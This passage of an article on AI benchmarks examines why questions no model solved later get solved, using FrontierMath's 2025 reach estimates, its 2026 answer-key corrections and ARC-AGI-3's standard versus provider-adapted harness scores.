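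For larger panels, the share of always-solved questions that survives rewording depends on whether the models lose the same questions. Suppose each of twelve models loses 18% of its successes when the wording changes. If they all lose the same questions, 82% of the always-solved set would survive. If their losses are independent, only 9% would. The true share is probably well above 9%, because questions that every model solves tend to be easier than the average question that a given model solves.

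The never-solved set is even more sensitive to wording, since one success by any model under any wording removes a question. If twelve models each independently solved 64% of their failures under some other wording, almost no never-solved questions would remain. In practice, many more would probably remain, because questions that a whole panel fails are usually harder than one model's typical failure, and rewording can't correct a wrong answer key.

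The single-model results limit the size of these sets. One of the 21 models tested on GSM8K had mixed results across wordings on 71.3% of the questions, so at most 28.7% can be solved by every model under every wording. The median model failed every wording of only 2.2% of the questions, so there are at most about 20 questions, out of 902, that all 21 models failed under every wording. Faghih and colleagues have published the models' full answers, so others should be able to calculate both sets exactly.

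The medical results similarly limit how many shared successes can survive a change of format. All twelve models solved the same 1,162 of the 2,576 questions when given answer options. The weakest model solved only 30.1% of the full set, or about 775 questions, without the options. At least 387 of the 1,162 shared successes, a third, would therefore be lost, though some of those questions may make no sense without their options.

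## What happens to never-solved questions as models improve

A question that no model has solved may be solved later because models improve, because evaluators allow more attempts, provide new tools or correct a wrong answer key, or because a model saw the question in training. Two benchmarks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, went from mostly unsolved to almost completely solved within a year, and their records make it possible to distinguish some of these reasons.

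### FrontierMath in October 2025

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model can't get them right by guessing repeatedly.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

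| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share | Gain from doubling the runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

On some other benchmarks, each doubling of the number of runs raises the share of problems solved by about the same amount. If that continued indefinitely, enough runs would solve every problem. On FrontierMath, the gain shrank by about one percentage point with each doubling. Epoch estimated that the share GPT-5 solves would level off below 50%, although it couldn't rule out very slow growth beyond that.

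Epoch drew ten problems at random from those that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed, so the model's average success rate on these ten problems was probably below 0.3%. The result is weaker evidence about the other unsolved problems. If GPT-5 could have solved a quarter of the unsolved problems with 100 more attempts at each, a random sample of ten would still include none of the solvable ones about one time in twenty.

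A problem can be within a model's reach by Epoch's standard even if the model fails it hundreds of times. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

Epoch then pooled all 127 runs it had across all models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. It was the only system in the pool with a web search tool, so its advantage may have come from the tool rather than the model.

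Epoch estimated that the pooled models could solve at most 70% of the problems, a figure it describes as partly guesswork. Extrapolating the shrinking gains of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent added 7 percentage points, and Epoch allowed another 6 points for all the other models. It assumed that at most 10% of the problems were faulty, and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

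### Reliability and new capability

Epoch expected a model to score about 70% in the first half of 2026. It said that such a score would reflect better reliability if the gains came entirely from problems that some model had already solved, but a meaningful advance in capability if many came from problems that no model had solved.

A model that scored 70% would have solved 203 problems, including at least 38 that no model had solved before, because models have solved only 165 so far. A score of 57% or less could come entirely from those 165, even though 57% is almost double the best single-run score of 29%. Only the results for each problem can show how many of the solved problems were new.

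The two kinds of progress are harder to separate on long problems. In Epoch's ten-step example, raising the success rate on each step from 50% to 90% raises the rate for the whole problem from 0.1% to 35%. The problem would probably go from never solved to often solved and count as a new capability, even though the model had only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

### The corrected problems

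In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June, after a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after | Private problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 285 |
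| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 41 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 326 |

The review found errors in 42% of the problems, about four times the share that Epoch had allowed for in October. In Tiers 1 to 3, 128 problems were faulty, while the estimated ceiling of 70% left only about 87 unsolved. The estimate that a fifth of the benchmark was too hard for the models of 2025 therefore no longer has much support. Some of those problems may have been unsolved because correct answers didn't match the key.

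Later scores can't test the ceiling either, because it applied only to models available in October 2025 and the later scores come from a different set of questions. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on the corrected Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the best score as of September.

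Some of the increase comes from the corrections. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports, citing Epoch, that scores rose for all models on the new version while the rankings stayed similar. But the size of that effect for a given model doesn't show how many never-solved problems were faulty, and Epoch's release doesn't list which of the corrected problems any model had solved before.

### How many problems newer models solved as written

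Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, which is about 248 of the 285 private problems. Models had solved at most 165 of the 285 by October 2025, so Fable 5 solved at least 80 or so for the first time. But Epoch had corrected 123 problems in these tiers, and those could include all the newly solved ones. We therefore can't tell from the published totals whether Fable 5 solved any of the never-solved problems in its original form.

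Tier 4 allows a firmer conclusion because Epoch corrected fewer problems there. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that by October 2025, models had solved nine of the 48 private problems at least once. The calculation for two later models is:

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of 41 private problems | 36 | 40 |
| Solved by any model by October 2025, at most | 9 | 9 |
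| Newly solved, at least | 27 | 31 |
| Corrected in June 2026, at most | 12 | 12 |
| Newly solved without a correction, at least | 15 | 19 |

At least 19 of the 39 problems that no model had solved by October 2025 therefore needed no correction, and a model solved them within a year. This assumes that Epoch didn't quietly fix other Tier 4 problems before the June release. The number could be higher, since some of the corrected problems may have been among the nine already solved.

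More attempts can't explain this change, because Fable 5's accuracy counts single attempts, while the earlier nine include every problem solved in any run. Web search is also unlikely to explain it, because several of the 2025 models had it and Epoch's standard test setup offers only a tool for running Python code. However, Fable 5 ran at maximum reasoning effort, and the published results don't show how much it would have solved with less.

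Exposure in training is harder to rule out for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Anthropic doesn't have that access, so the 15 problems in Fable 5's column are better evidence of improved ability than the 19 in Astra's. But even in 2025, five of the eight problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 whose solutions Epoch had kept from OpenAI.

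GPT-5 Pro solved those eight problems over two runs. It solved six in each run, but not the same six, so after either run alone, two of the eight would have seemed beyond its ability.

### Games that people could solve and models could not

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells and chooses one action per turn. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the developers kept only the games that at least two of the ten completed (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Some people could therefore solve each game, but a typical person might not.

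In March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. The score depends on efficiency as well as on how many games a model solves. For each level a model finishes, its credit is the human number of actions divided by its own, squared, so taking twice as many actions as people earns 25%. The organisers stop a model once it has used about five times as many actions as people need, when finishing the level is worth only 4%. A model could therefore complete six of the 55 games in the main test set as slowly as allowed and still score below 0.5%. A low score suggests that most games went unsolved, but it doesn't show how many games no model solved.

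A score of 100% is easier to interpret because a model must finish every level to reach it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists that score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. But GPT-6.2 Astra reached it only in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, as Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

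The two setups differ in what a model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the original test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and short notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off.

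On the 25 public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. With the new settings, Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. That game would have counted as never solved under the official setup, even though an existing model could solve it.

ARC Prize now reports both setups. The table shows scores on its main test set, with those for GPT-6 Astra taken from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize.

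| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard column shows the effect of newer models, and each row shows the effect of the setup. The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% combines both effects, but that comparison spread when GPT-6 Astra came out. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the comparison and admits that TNW had published it too. The models had still clearly improved, since Sol's successor gained 55 percentage points with the setup unchanged.

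The relative importance of the standard and adapted scores depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and thinks a truly general system should cope with those conditions. OpenAI considers its own settings more realistic because its products use them. The human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapted setup is closer to theirs in that respect.

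Changing the setup doesn't help with every game. In *ARC-AGI-3*, outside researchers wrote special test software after seeing three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. So the model could read the grid and enter moves well enough to win the first. Its continued failure on the other game could reflect a missing ability or just another unsuitable setup.

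Keeping the test games private doesn't stop companies from training models on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whose puzzles represent colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't explained which number stood for which colour. For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation made the private games different from the public ones, but a company could still generate thousands of games for training. Systems built specifically for the benchmark can do well, as the winner of its 2026 competition scored 72.56% on private games.

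### Identifying why a question left the set

Each reason can be isolated by changing one condition and keeping the others fixed.

| Possible reason | Comparison that would isolate it | Closest available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Run the same model again in the same setup | GPT-5 solved 85 FrontierMath problems in one run and 134 in 32 |
| Better model | Give a new model the unchanged questions in the old setup | At least 15 uncorrected Tier 4 problems; ARC-AGI-3's standard scores |
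| New tools or settings | Test the same model in both setups | GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Corrected key | Regrade old answers with the new key | None published for FrontierMath |
| Exposure in training | Compare questions the developer could and could not have seen | OpenAI's partial access to Tier 4 |

Regrading would be the simplest way to fill the gap in the FrontierMath record. Where Epoch changed only the answer key, it could check GPT-5's October 2025 answers against the corrected key. A match would show that GPT-5 could have solved the problem all along. Where Epoch also changed the problem's text, GPT-5 would have to attempt the new version.

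Stump and colleagues did something similar with the Leipzig mathematics questions. During the second and third stages of testing, the questions' authors corrected four answers, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The published counts for each stage include these corrections, so the fall in unsolved questions between stages isn't just a result of fixing the answer keys. The corrections also show why dates alone can't separate the effect of better models from that of better keys. Stronger models help find mistakes in the keys, so both improve at about the same time.

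A never-solved set therefore needs a date, a list of models and a description of the setup. For example, as of October 2025, 125 private FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1 to 3 remained unsolved after 127 runs of the models Epoch had tested, mostly without web search and graded by the original answer keys. A later model, another hundred runs, a search tool or a corrected key could each have reduced the number of unsolved problems.

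Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes Epoch's next benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, as 68 significant problems that were open as of August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so grading doesn't require anyone to have solved them first. A mistake in translating a problem into Lean could still make it easier or harder, or turn it into a different problem from the one mathematicians wanted to solve.
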